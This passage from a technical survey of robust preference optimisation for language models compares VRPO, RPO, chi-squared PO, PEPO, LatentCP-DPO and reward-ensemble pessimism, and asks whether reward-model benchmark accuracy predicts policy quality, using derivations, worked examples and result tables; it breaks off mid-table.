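All these methods keep the Bradley–Terry loss, although real preferences can violate its assumptions. For example, people may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no reward function can reproduce. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning*, Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2025) accept that the main model is wrong and try to reduce the variance of its estimate.

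Their method, variance-reduced preference optimisation (VRPO), first trains a more flexible auxiliary model to predict preferences. Let $m_\theta(x,y_1,y_2)$ be the policy's loss on a pair, averaged over the labels that the auxiliary model predicts. VRPO minimises

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big[\ell_i - m_\theta(x_i,y_{i,1},y_{i,2})\big] + \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbb{E}_{y_1,y_2\sim\pi_{\rm ref}}\big[m_\theta(x_i,y_1,y_2)\big].$$

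If $\pi_{\rm ref}$ generated the labelled responses, the two terms in $m_\theta$ cancel on average, so the target stays the same. Developers can sample as many fresh pairs as they like for the last term, which removes much of the variation from the choice of pairs in the dataset and leaves mainly the randomness of the labels.

In the earlier three-response example, the limited policy can raise A relative to the bad response C only by lowering B, which is as good as A. If the dataset happens to compare A with C more often than B with C, training shifts the policy towards A. VRPO corrects for that imbalance. If the model is correctly specified, the expected gradient on every pair is zero at the solution, so the imbalance has no effect and VRPO has no advantage in large samples.

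Ye and colleagues prove that VRPO's estimate has a lower variance when the model is wrong and the auxiliary model is accurate. They break down the expected loss in true reward as

$$R(\bar\theta) + \mathrm{trace}\big(\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta)\,(-\nabla^2 J(\bar\theta))\big) + \text{smaller terms},$$

where $\bar\theta$ is the best fit with unlimited data, $R(\bar\theta)$ is its loss and $J$ is the expected true reward. VRPO reduces only the second term. In the three-response example, $R(\bar\theta)$ is the cost of giving C a third of the time, and VRPO converges to exactly that policy. It may even do slightly worse on the way. Expected reward is at its lowest at $\bar\theta$, so $-\nabla^2 J$ is negative there and chance deviations in either direction improve the policy. Lower variance helps only when expected reward curves downwards around the best fit.

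A further theorem shows that VRPO has the right target when the main model is correctly specified and at least one of $\pi_{\rm ref}$ and the auxiliary model is correct. In a test on film reviews, the expected reward was about 0.95 with both correct, between 0.8 and 0.95 with one correct, and below 0.8 with neither correct.

On Anthropic's dialogues, GPT-4o-mini preferred VRPO's responses to DPO's about 80% of the time. Gains on Reddit summaries were modest, which Ye and colleagues attribute to a poor match between $\pi_{\rm ref}$ and the model that produced the summaries. They checked that a change in the loss function did not explain the dialogue result, since DPO with the same change lost to ordinary DPO. They did not rule out that the result came from the policy learning from the auxiliary model's predictions on fresh pairs. Training DPO on pairs labelled by that model would test this.

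### A small shift in the data can be a large reward error

The guarantees of distributionally robust DPO limit the loss on comparisons from a nearby distribution, but not the reward error on the responses the policy generates. Where preferences are nearly unanimous, a small change in preference probability corresponds to a large change in the reward gap.

The difference is larger for rare responses. In the earlier example, $\pi_{\rm ref}$ gives a bad response once in a thousand times, and $\hat r$ scores it +1 instead of −1. Only about 0.2% of pairs drawn from $\pi_{\rm ref}$ compare a bad response with a good one, so labels that follow $\hat r$ are within 0.001 of labels that follow $r^*$ in both total variation and KL divergence. Even a very small radius therefore includes the true label distribution. A DPO policy that fits the wrong labels perfectly has an average loss on correctly labelled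 pairs only 0.0009 above the minimum, but at $\beta = 0.1$ it gives the bad response 96% of the time.

Limiting that harm requires a worst case over rewards instead of datasets.

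## Does pessimism about the reward protect the policy?

Pessimism protects the policy from errors in $\hat r$ that the data cannot rule out, as long as the developer's set of candidate rewards includes the true one. The resulting policy is then nearly as good as any policy that the data cover well, even if the data cover few other responses. Pessimism does not help with errors that all the candidate rewards share, and it can make the policy avoid good responses that are rare in the data.

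### Why the data need not cover everything

Let $\mathcal R$ be the *uncertainty set*, the set of rewards that the developer considers consistent with the data. Pessimism values each policy under the least favourable reward in the set,

$$V(\pi) = \min_{r\in\mathcal R} J_r(\pi),$$

and chooses the policy $\tilde\pi$ for which $V$ is highest. Since preference data leave a constant per prompt undetermined, rewards have to be measured relative to some baseline, such as the average reward of a fixed policy.

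Compare $\tilde\pi$ with any other policy $\pi$, and let $r_\pi$ be the least favourable reward for $\pi$. If $\mathcal R$ contains $r^*$, then

$$J_{r^*}(\tilde\pi) \;\ge\; V(\tilde\pi) \;\ge\; V(\pi) \;=\; J_{r_\pi}(\pi).$$

The first step holds because the true reward cannot be less favourable than the worst reward in the set, and the second because $\tilde\pi$ maximises $V$. Subtracting from $J_{r^*}(\pi)$ cancels the KL penalty and leaves

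$$J_{r^*}(\pi) - J_{r^*}(\tilde\pi) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_\pi[r^* - r_\pi].$$

The right-hand side averages the uncertainty over the responses of $\pi$ and does not involve the responses of $\tilde\pi$. With $\pi = \pi^*$, it is small whenever the data are enough to estimate the reward accurately on the responses that a good policy gives.

Suppose $\mathcal R$ contains every reward within a root mean squared distance $e$ of $\hat r$ on the data. Then $r^*$ and $r_\pi$ are at most $2e$ apart, and the change-of-measure inequality bounds the regret by $2\,C(\pi^*)\,e$, where $C$ is the coverage coefficient. For ordinary training, the bound is $(C(\pi^*) + C(\hat\pi))\,e$. In the earlier example, where $\hat r$ scores a one-in-a-thousand bad response +1 instead of −1, $e$ is 0.063. At $\beta = 0.1$, $C(\pi^*)$ is 1 and $C(\hat\pi)$ is 30, so pessimism lowers the bound on regret from 1.98 to 0.13.

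### From an adversarial reward to a supervised term

Searching an explicit uncertainty set for the worst reward is impractical for a language model. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, replaced the set with a trade-off. An imaginary adversary may pick any reward, but pays for picking one that fits the preference data badly. The policy solves

$$\max_\pi \min_r \Big\{\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y_0\sim\pi_{\rm base}}\big[r(x,y) - r(x,y_0)\big] - \eta\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\rm ref}) + \mathcal L(r)\Big\},$$

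where $\mathcal L$ is the average Bradley–Terry loss and $\pi_{\rm base}$ is a baseline policy. A larger $\eta$ makes the adversary care more about hurting the policy and less about fitting the data.

The objective becomes easy to train after swapping the maximum and the minimum. For a fixed reward, the best policy is the Gibbs policy $\pi_r$, which achieves $\beta\log Z_r$. That leaves

$$\min_r\Big\{\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{y_0\sim\pi_{\rm base}}\big[\beta\log Z_r(x) - r(x,y_0)\big] + \mathcal L(r)\Big\}.$$

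Running the Gibbs formula backwards, as in DPO, turns the bracket into $-\beta\log\big(\pi_r(y_0\mid x)/\pi_{\rm ref}(y_0\mid x)\big)$. The reference probability does not depend on $r$, so dropping it gives

$$\min_\theta\Big\{\mathcal L_{\rm DPO}(\theta) + \eta\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y_0\sim\pi_{\rm base}}\big[-\log\pi_\theta(y_0\mid x)\big]\Big\}.$$

The second term is the ordinary supervised loss for imitating $\pi_{\rm base}$. In practice, the winning responses serve as the baseline. Others had already added such a term to DPO because it worked, and this derivation explains it as pessimism. The method is called regularised preference optimisation (RPO).

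The paper's smallest example has three responses, A, B and C, with true rewards 1, 0.5 and 0, and a single comparison in which A beat B. DPO's loss depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of A and B. Setting B's probability to zero minimises the loss no matter how the policy divides the rest between A and C, so a policy that gives C half the time can still minimise it. The supervised term favours putting probability on A, which removes C.

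With $\eta$ and $\beta$ both proportional to $1/\sqrt n$, they prove that the loss in true reward relative to any policy $\pi$ shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, with a constant that depends on how well the data cover $\pi$ and the baseline. For rewards between 0 and $R$, the constant also contains $(1+e^R)^2$, which is about 22,000 at $R = 5$.

RPO was tested on two 7-billion-parameter models, one based on Mistral and the other on Gemma. MT-Bench scores answers from 1 to 10. AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often a judge prefers the model's answer to GPT-4's, and the rates given here are adjusted for answer length.

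| Measure | Mistral, DPO | Mistral, RPO | Gemma, DPO | Gemma, RPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against the other method | 44.0% | 56.0% | 46.0% | 54.0% |
| MT-Bench | 7.28 | 7.38 | 7.69 | 7.92 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 21.2% | 23.3% | 15.4% | 15.5% |

All the differences favour RPO, but they are small. The head-to-head rates come from 150 prompts, so chance could move them by 8 points. RPO also kept the probability of the winning responses higher during training, which the researchers present as a sign of less over-optimisation. But the supervised term raises that probability directly, so it would be higher whether or not the policy improved.

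#### The swap needs a convex set of rewards

We can swap the order of the maximum and minimum if the average of any two candidate rewards is also a candidate. The set of linear rewards satisfies this, and so does the set of all functions with a Lipschitz constant of at most $L$. The set of rewards that a given neural network can represent generally does not.

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) shows that DPO with a supervised term can then fail. In its example, a safe response has reward 0.5 and probability 1/2 under $\pi_{\rm ref}$, while two rare responses each have probability $1/(2n)$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons. The reward class contains only two reward functions, each of which gives one rare response a reward of 1 and the other 0. With 1,000 comparisons, there is a 14% chance that none includes either rare response, in which case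 both reward functions fit the data equally well.

A policy chosen before the adversary moves has to do well under both rewards, so it favours the safe response. If the order is swapped so that the adversary moves first, training settles on one of the two rewards and treats it as correct. If that reward is the wrong one, at $\beta = 0.05$ the policy gives the worthless rare response about 96% of the time. The supervised term doesn't favour either candidate policy, because both imitate $\pi_{\rm ref}$ equally well. A larger $\beta$ avoids this failure but makes the policy too cautious elsewhere, and the paper proves that no choice of $\beta$ makes the loss shrink faster than $1/\log n$.

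### Penalising poor coverage directly

Their alternative is chi-squared preference optimisation ($\chi$PO), which changes the penalty on the policy and needs no adversary. Assume that $\pi_{\rm ref}$ wrote the labelled responses and that $\hat r$ has a root mean squared error of $e$ on them. The estimate can then overstate the value of a policy by at most $C(\pi)\,e$, and

$$C(\pi)\,e \;\le\; \beta\,C(\pi)^2 + \frac{e^2}{4\beta},$$

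because the right side minus the left is a perfect square. Maximising $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r] - \beta\,C(\pi)^2$ therefore maximises a lower limit on the true reward, apart from a constant. Comparing the chosen policy with any $\pi$, as before, gives a loss in true reward of at most

$$C(\pi)\,e + \beta\,C(\pi)^2 + \frac{e^2}{4\beta}.$$

The bound is smallest at $\beta = e/(2C(\pi))$, where it equals $2\,C(\pi)\,e$. It again does not depend on the coverage of the trained policy. Since $C^2$ is one plus the $\chi^2$ divergence, this result supports penalising that divergence.

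To train on pairs without a separate reward model, $\chi$PO needs a formula that recovers the reward from the policy. The $\chi^2$ penalty alone can push some probabilities to exactly zero, which breaks the formula, so $\chi$PO keeps the KL penalty as well. With $z = \pi/\pi_{\rm ref}$, the combined penalty is the average of $\frac12(z-1)^2 + z\log z$ under $\pi_{\rm ref}$. Its derivative gives the *link function*

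$$\phi(z) = z + \log z,$$

and the reward equals $\beta\,\phi(z)$ plus a constant per prompt. DPO uses $\log z$ alone. $\chi$PO replaces it with $\phi(z)$ in the DPO loss and clips the resulting margins.

The extra $z$ makes the policy much less sensitive to the reward. At $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the ratio $z$ can reach about 22,000 under the KL penalty, but it cannot exceed $1 + R/\beta = 11$ under the combined penalty. The inverse of $\phi$ has a slope below 1, so $z$ is Lipschitz in the reward, and a uniform error of $\varepsilon$ changes it by at most $2\varepsilon/\beta$. In the example with rare bad responses at $\beta = 0.1$, the policy gives a bad response 0.9% of the time instead of 96%.

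For a finite class of $N$ candidate policies that contains the optimum under the combined penalty, Huang and colleagues prove that the loss in true reward relative to any policy $\pi$ is at most of order

$$V e^{2R}\,C(\pi)\sqrt{\frac{\log(N/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $V$ limits the implicit reward gaps. This requires choosing $\beta$ to suit $C(\pi)$, which the developer does not know. Without that knowledge, $C(\pi)$ becomes $C(\pi)^2$.

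They trained Pythia-1B to summarise Reddit posts and asked GPT-4o to compare its summaries with the dataset's own.

| $\beta$ | Passes through the data | $\chi$PO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At their best settings, $\chi$PO and DPO perform about equally well, but a poor choice of $\beta$ or too much training harms $\chi$PO far less. The version of $\chi$PO they ran differs from the one they analysed because the $z$ term made training unstable. In five of the six settings they replaced $z$ with $z^{1/4}$, for which they expect a similar guarantee with a slower rate. They also tuned two parameters that DPO does not have, which may explain part of $\chi$PO's lead.

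### Pessimism without knowing who wrote the responses

$\chi$PO treats a response as uncertain if $\pi_{\rm ref}$ rarely generates it. That works when $\pi_{\rm ref}$ generated the labelled responses, but many datasets contain responses from other models whose output probabilities are unavailable. UltraFeedback, for example, includes answers from GPT-4.

*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) shows how $\chi$PO can go wrong when $\pi_{\rm ref}$ differs from the distribution that produced the data. In an example with three responses, the best one made up 93% of the data, but $\pi_{\rm ref}$ gave it a probability of only 0.025%. $\chi$PO treated that response's high estimated reward as unreliable and chose a worse response, even though there was enough data to estimate the reward well.

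Their method, PEPO, infers uncertainty from disagreement. It divides the comparisons into $L$ separate parts and trains a DPO policy $\pi_\ell$ on each, with a small shift in the loss that makes every policy slightly conservative about the winner. The final policy is

$$\pi_{\rm out}(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \min_{\ell}\; \pi_\ell(y\mid x)\,e^{-\zeta_\ell(x)}.$$

Here $\zeta_\ell$ is the average log-ratio that policy $\ell$ gives to responses from the other parts, which puts the policies' implicit rewards on a common scale. An implicit reward is $\beta$ times a log-ratio, so taking the lowest probability amounts to taking the lowest reward, and a response becomes likely only if every policy gives it a high implicit reward.

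The proof that this is pessimistic starts from a single pair. If the first response won $k$ of $N$ comparisons in one part, the shifted loss aims for a win probability of $k/(N+2)$ instead of $k/N$. The chance that all $L$ members still overestimate the true probability is at most $e^{-2L/7}$. Covering every pair at once requires

$$L \;\ge\; \tfrac72 \log\big(|\mathcal X|\,|\mathcal A|^2/\delta\big)$$

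members, where $|\mathcal X|$ and $|\mathcal A|$ are the numbers of prompts and responses. The regularised regret then depends on the coverage of the comparison policy alone, and falls as $1/\sqrt n$ or, with a strong enough penalty, as $1/(\beta n)$.

The theorem is hard to apply to language models. For a single prompt with 40-token answers and a vocabulary of 50,000, it requires about 3,000 ensemble members, while the experiments used two to four. With three, the bound allows up to a 42% chance that all of them overestimate a given pair's margin. The number of comparisons needed to guarantee a given regret also grows with the square of the number of possible responses. Finally, the proof lets each pair's margin vary independently, although response A's margin over C must equal A's margin over B plus B's margin over C.

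In the main test, Barla and colleagues trained models on UltraFeedback and used Llama-3-70B to compare each model's answers before and after preference training.

| Starting model | PEPO | $\chi$PO | DPO with supervised term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

The leads exceed the sampling error from the choice of prompts, but each model had only one training run. The figures come from each method's best epoch, so they do not show how well performance holds up with further training. In the learning curves, DPO's win rate rose for a few epochs and then dropped sharply on every base model, while PEPO's levelled off once the ensemble was large enough.

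These results also come from a shortcut that takes the minimum at each token. The exact method draws a response from one member and accepts it only if the other members assign it a high enough probability. As training continued, the acceptance rate fell towards zero, and one evaluation took about 80 hours instead of 1.25. On the Mistral-based models, adding more members eventually made the results worse because each member was trained on less data.

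### Conformal uncertainty sets

*Conformal prediction* uses held-out data to build sets that contain the right answer with a chosen probability, whatever model produced the predictions. *LatentCP-DPO* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses it to find plausible reward gaps.

The method trains a pilot DPO policy on some of the labelled comparisons and holds out the rest. For each held-out comparison, it computes the surprise of the actual label, which is minus the log of the probability the pilot assigns to that label. It then sets a threshold that a share $1-\gamma$ of these values fall below. For a new pair, the *prediction set* contains every label whose surprise is below the threshold. If new pairs resemble the held-out ones, the set excludes the actual label with probability at most $\gamma$.

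The prediction set is for the random label, but the reward needs a set of possible gaps. This second set contains every gap under which the Bradley–Terry model gives the prediction set a probability of at least $1-\gamma/\alpha$, for some $\alpha > \gamma$. It excludes the true gap only on pairs where the label has more than a $\gamma/\alpha$ chance of falling outside the prediction set. Since that chance is at most $\gamma$ on average, this happens on at most a share $\alpha$ of pairs, by Markov's inequality. If real preferences differ from the Bradley–Terry model by an average total variation of $\Delta$, the limit becomes $\alpha(1 + \Delta/\gamma)$.

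A final round of training uses unlabelled pairs and maximises the worst-case expected log-likelihood over these gaps. With $\alpha = 0.3$ and $\gamma = 0.04$, a pair whose prediction set contains only one label gets a target margin of 1.87, or 87% confidence, whatever the true gap. If the set contains both labels, the target is zero. For a single-label set, the loss has the same form as the one TPO uses to protect against flipped labels, with $\gamma/\alpha$ as the flip probability.

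This is weaker than the pessimism in the opening argument, which needs the whole true reward to lie in the set. Here the true gap may lie outside the set on up to 30% of pairs, and that limit applies to pairs like those in the data, not to pairs that the trained policy would produce. The worst case is also measured by the fit to preferences instead of the policy's value. Liu, Xu and colleagues do bound the regularised regret, but their coverage factor takes the worst case over all candidate policies, so the data must still cover more than $\pi^*$.

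On HelpSteer2, a set of human preferences, a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 59.7% test accuracy with LatentCP-DPO, compared with 58.4% with DPO. With 20% of the training labels flipped, DPO's accuracy fell from 57.1% to 54.1% between the fourth and eighth epochs, while LatentCP-DPO's stayed near 57.4%. The main experiment, with Qwen3-8B, tested how well each policy predicted rankings of six responses from Nectar, another preference dataset. At equal coverage, LatentCP-DPO's prediction sets were 2.8% smaller than DPO's, and its pairwise accuracy was 66.6%, compared with DPO's 66.5%. A separate reward model scored LatentCP-DPO's written answers at 0.1247 and DPO's at 0.1238. The method seems to limit overfitting to noisy labels, but there is little evidence yet that it improves the policy's written answers.

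### One formula for reward ensembles

Developers who keep a separate reward model can train several and combine their scores. Coste and colleagues compared taking the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) derives all three rules from one expression.

Treat the reward of a response as uncertain, with distribution $p$. An adversary may replace $p$ with a worse distribution $Q$, at a cost of $\beta$ times the KL divergence between them. The worst case is

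$$\tilde r = \min_Q\big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\|p)\big\} = -\beta\log\mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big].$$

This is the Gibbs calculation with the sign of the reward reversed. A very large $\beta$ makes the adversary powerless and leaves the mean. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the formula approaches the lowest reward that $p$ allows, which for an ensemble is the lowest score. For a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, it is exactly

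$$\tilde r = \mu - \frac{s^2}{2\beta}.$$

When $\beta = 0.1$, a response whose reward has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.3 gets an effective reward of $1 - 0.09/0.2 = 0.55$. A second response with a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.1 gets 0.75. Training on the means multiplies the odds of the first response over the second by 7.4, while training on the effective rewards divides them by 7.4.

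The penalty has the same form as the quadratic regret bound, $\varepsilon^2/(2\beta)$, and also becomes small when the uncertainty is well below $\beta$, so $\tilde r$ is not always a safe lower bound on the true reward. At a standard deviation of 0.3, the penalty is 1.5 standard deviations, and the true reward falls below $\tilde r$ about 7% of the time. At 0.05, the penalty is a quarter of a standard deviation, and the true reward falls below $\tilde r$ 40% of the time.

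The normal formula, which uses only the mean and variance, can also penalise a response too much. If eight of ten reward models score a response 1 and the other two score it 0, the exact formula gives 0.16 at $\beta = 0.1$, but the normal formula gives −0.09, lower than any of the ten scores. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the normal formula for small ensembles, because a few scores give little information about the finer shape of a distribution. With five members, even the variance estimate has a typical error of 71%.

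The KL penalty on the policy and the penalty on the adversary do different jobs. Using the same $\beta$ for both is a convenience, and the researchers note that a developer can set them separately. Uncertainty about the reward does not by itself justify lowering it. A Bayesian derivation in the same paper reverses both signs and raises the reward in the example to 1.45. Because the objective is linear in the reward, a developer who trusts $p$ and wants only the highest expected value should use the mean. Lowering the reward below the mean makes sense as insurance, or when $p$ is not trustworthy.

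### Errors that every member shares

Disagreement between the reward models reveals only the part of their error that they don't share. Suppose the models overrate confidently wrong answers by 1 on average, because the labellers did, with a standard deviation of 0.1 between models. At $\beta = 0.1$ the formula subtracts 0.05. The remaining error of 0.95 still multiplies the odds of such an answer by about 13,000.

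Hahami and colleagues, citing Eisenstein and colleagues, acknowledge that the members of an ensemble can share failure modes, and say that the variance helps only if it tracks the model's epistemic uncertainty. Training each member on different comparisons, as PEPO does, makes their sampling errors independent but cannot remove a bias in the labels. PEPO's members also start from the same $\pi_{\rm ref}$ and share most of their weights, so they may agree about a response only because none of them has learned anything about it.

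A shared error leaves $r^*$ outside the uncertainty set, so the first inequality in the opening argument can fail. If some reward in the set is within $\zeta$ of $r^*$ on every response, the bound rises by only $\zeta$. If that reward is close to $r^*$ only on average, the extra term depends on how often $\tilde\pi$ gives the responses where the gap is large, and the coverage of the trained policy matters again. No test on the data can confirm that the set is big enough, for the same reason that no test can establish a uniform error.

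The guarantees also require preferences to follow the Bradley–Terry model. Huang, Zhan and colleagues prove that, without this assumption, having data that cover the best policy is not enough. They construct two preference patterns and show that every method falls short by a fixed amount on at least one of them, however many comparisons it has.

### What caution gives up

Suppose that the rare response in the running example is correctly scored at +1, but the data only show that its reward lies between −1 and +1. At $\beta = 0.1$, $\pi^*$ would give this response 96% of the time. A fully pessimistic policy treats its reward as −1 and almost never gives it, so its true reward is 0.96 lower than that of $\pi^*$ and its regularised regret is 0.31. $\chi$PO gives the response 0.9% of the time, whether its true reward is +1 or −1.

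This is consistent with the theorems, which guarantee only that the learned policy matches policies that the data cover. Huang, Zhan and colleagues call that guarantee "effectively the best one can hope for" when no new labels are available. The earlier lower bound for methods that rely on a fixed $\hat r$ supports their claim.

Some of the loss in policy quality is avoidable, however. LatentCP-DPO pulls margins towards fixed targets even where data are plentiful, and Liu, Xu and colleagues prove that the resulting bias can persist no matter how many unlabelled pairs they add. In their simulation, regret fell from 0.00057 with 128 pairs to 0.000027 with about a million, where it levelled off. The remaining regret is small in this case, but their lower bound shows that its size depends on the calibration data and the chosen error rates.

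New labels can remove the uncertainty. If ordinary responses have a reward of 0, the rare response would win 73% of comparisons with them if its reward is +1, and 27% if its reward is −1. The majority result of 21 such comparisons would identify the correct reward about 99% of the time. But only about one in 500 pairs drawn from $\pi_{\rm ref}$ contains both a rare response and an ordinary one, so collecting 21 at random would take more than 10,000 labels.

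## Does a more accurate reward model give a better policy in practice?

A more accurate reward model gives a better policy only up to a point. Reward models that rank responses very badly produce bad policies, but among reasonably accurate ones, the benchmark score poorly predicts which will train the best policy. The score is a better predictor when developers use the reward model only to pick the best of a few finished responses.

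### Accuracy ignores the size of errors

None of the bounds uses ranking accuracy, the usual benchmark score. Suppose two responses differ in true reward by 0.001 and $\hat r$ swaps their rewards. The accuracy of $\hat r$ on that pair is 0%, but its uniform error is 0.001, so at $\beta = 0.1$ the regularised regret is at most 0.000005. In the earlier example with rare bad responses, $\hat r$ has an accuracy of 99.8% on pairs drawn from $\pi_{\rm ref}$, yet at $\beta = 0.1$ the trained policy gives a bad response 96% of the time.

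Accuracy also doesn't depend on the scale of the scores. Multiplying every score by ten leaves the ranking unchanged but has the same effect on the Gibbs policy as dividing $\beta$ by ten.

Calibration comes closer than accuracy to measuring the size of errors. A reward model is calibrated if, when its scores imply a 73% chance that a response is best, that response is best 73% of the time. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) finds that well-calibrated public reward models tend to be accurate, though the correlation is imperfect. Like accuracy, calibration is an average over the test set, so it can hide a rare but serious error.

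### Nine reward models with nearly the same result

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark of 1,865 prompts. On most of them, the reward model must pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing scores 25%. To see whether the benchmark predicts training results, they used 17 reward models to train Tülu 3 8B SFT, an open-weight model, with PPO at $\beta = 0.05$. They also tested best-of-16 selection from the model's responses before PPO.

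The model averaged 54.1 over nine tasks before training. Best-of-16 scores come from a different set of tasks, so they are not comparable with the PPO scores.

| Reward model | Benchmark score | After PPO | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu-based, highest score | 68.5 | 59.8 | 52.4 |
| Tülu-based, best policy | 55.5 | 60.7 | 51.5 |
| Tülu-based, lowest of the nine strong models | 49.8 | 60.2 | 48.0 |
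| Three weak models | 41.4 | 56.4 | 49.8 |
| | 22.1 | 54.2 | 39.7 |
| | 6.1 | 38.0 | 20.8 |
| Tülu-based, different training prompts | 67.1 | 57.0 | 50.0 |
| Llama-based, highest score | 72.6 | 54.5 | 56.4 |

Nine of the reward models came from the same model family as the policy, had trained on similar prompts and scored at least 49.8 on the benchmark. Their scores spanned almost 19 points, but the policies trained with them all scored between 59.5 and 60.7. The best policy came from the reward model with the second-lowest score. The correlation between reward-model and policy scores is −0.26, but this is weak evidence of a relationship because the policies differ by only 1.2 points.

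For each reward model, Malik and colleagues report the best checkpoint from several training configurations, which hides any decline later in training and may have narrowed the differences between policies. DPO on the same preference data reached 60.3, so the data or the tasks may also have limited how much a better reward model could improve the policy.

Accuracy clearly matters among the least accurate reward models. The three weak models were trained on deliberately reversed preferences. The one with accuracy close to chance left the policy's quality unchanged, and the one that usually scored wrong answers higher than right ones made the policy much worse.

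The most accurate reward model barely improved the policy. It was based on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which shares a base model with Tülu but was post-trained differently. Lowering the KL penalty did not close the gap. Poor coverage could explain why reward models trained on different prompts did worse, but it does not fully explain this case. Another Llama-based reward model was trained on the same preference dataset as several Tülu-based ones, and its policy still reached only 56.4.

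### Why selection is more forgiving

The same Llama-based reward model gave the best result in best-of-16 selection. Across 113 reward models, Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between benchmark score and best-of-16 performance. The correlation is this high partly because the models vary widely in quality. Among the nine strong models it is 0.71, and it falls to 0.35 without the weakest of the nine.

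Best-of-$N$ selection depends only on the order of the reward model's scores, and accuracy measures how often the model orders pairs correctly. Razin and colleagues prove that a reward model that ranks every pair correctly is optimal for best-of-$N$, however large the errors in its scores.

Selection also can't change the policy much. If the scores have no ties, then however bad the reward model is, the coverage coefficient relative to $\pi_{\rm ref}$ is $N/\sqrt{2N-1}$, or 2.9 for $N = 16$. PPO has no such limit. At $\beta = 0.05$, a reward gap of 1 between two responses multiplies the odds of the higher-reward one over the other by about 485 million under the Gibbs policy.

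### Accuracy on which prompts?

A benchmark can predict training results much better if its prompts resemble the intended use. In *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained the same Tülu model on multilingual prompts with each of 17 reward models, then tested the resulting policies on questions about different cultures. Accuracy on their own benchmark, which covers ten cultures, accounted for more than 60% of the variation in policy performance, compared with less than 10% for accuracy on M-RewardBench, a translation of a general English benchmark.

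Both benchmarks measure ranking accuracy, so the difference comes from their prompts and responses. This fits the theory's emphasis on coverage, since we can infer little about a reward model's errors on questions about local customs from its errors on translated general questions. However, Zhang and colleagues chose final tests that closely matched their own benchmark, so the benchmark may predict other kinds of performance less well.

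The evidence is weaker for *Personalized RewardBench*, in which Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) test whether reward models recognise what a particular user wants. They used six reward models to train a policy with half a billion parameters. The rank correlation between benchmark scores and PPO results was 0.37 for their benchmark and 0.03 and 0.14 for two older ones. With only six reward models, a benchmark unrelated to policy quality would reach 0.37 about a quarter of the time. The paper gives narrow confidence intervals for each reward model's accuracy, but these do not reduce the uncertainty in the correlation.

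### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A reward model can also choose the right response for a reason that fails elsewhere. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) studies generative reward models, which write out their reasoning before they choose. In one illustration, a user is upset about a failed presentation. The reward model correctly prefers a sympathetic reply to a clinical one, but its stated reason is that the sympathetic reply has bullet points. A policy trained on that preference could learn to add bullet points instead of sympathy.

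Two reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, differed in accuracy by less than one percentage point on each of three benchmarks. When each was used to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy, the policy improved steadily with Qwen3-14B but eventually became much worse with RRM-32B. The reward rose in both cases. On the HelpSteer3 benchmark, 59% of RRM-32B's correct choices had unsound reasons, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. Gemini-3-Pro judged the reasons by comparing each explanation with a reference explanation.

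They then correlated policy performance with ordinary accuracy and with a stricter score that requires both the right choice and a sound reason. On HelpSteer3, the correlation was 0.366 with ordinary accuracy and 0.947 with the stricter score. Both figures come from only seven reward models, with accuracies between about 73% and 76%. Readers can use the published scores to recalculate the correlations without RRM-32B.

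| Score on HelpSteer3 | All seven reward models | Without RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Accuracy with sound reasons | 0.95 | 0.90 |

Accuracy therefore appears to fail mostly because of one reward model. That failure still matters, because a developer relying on accuracy would have had no warning. Checking the reasons can help because a bad reason points to errors on responses outside the test set.

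Making answers longer is a common shortcut of this kind. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), training with a 7-billion-parameter reward model raised the reward mainly by making answers longer, while answer length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one. Larger reward models led to better policies, but those with higher scores on the original RewardBench did not reliably do so.

### Accurate but slow

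Razin and colleagues identify a different problem, in which $\hat r$ ranks every response correctly but the policy still learns little from it. They study *policy gradient* methods such as PPO, which sample responses and make those with above-average scores more likely. If all the likely responses have nearly the same score, the gradient is close to zero.

Let $v$ be the variance of $\hat r$ over the initial policy's responses to a prompt, averaged over the training prompts. Their theorem states that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least

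$$\frac{c}{v^{1/3}}.$$

The result applies to the true reward as well as to $\hat r$. The constant $c$ depends on the size of the increase, the KL penalty, the maximum response length and how strongly the network's weights affect its token scores. Reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 multiplies the minimum time by ten. The proof assumes exact gradients and very small steps. Its main difficulty is that a small gradient could grow quickly, which it rules out by showing that low variance also keeps the higher derivatives small.

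Consider three responses that are equally likely at first, and two reward models.

| Response | True reward | First reward model | Second reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.02 | 1 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0 |
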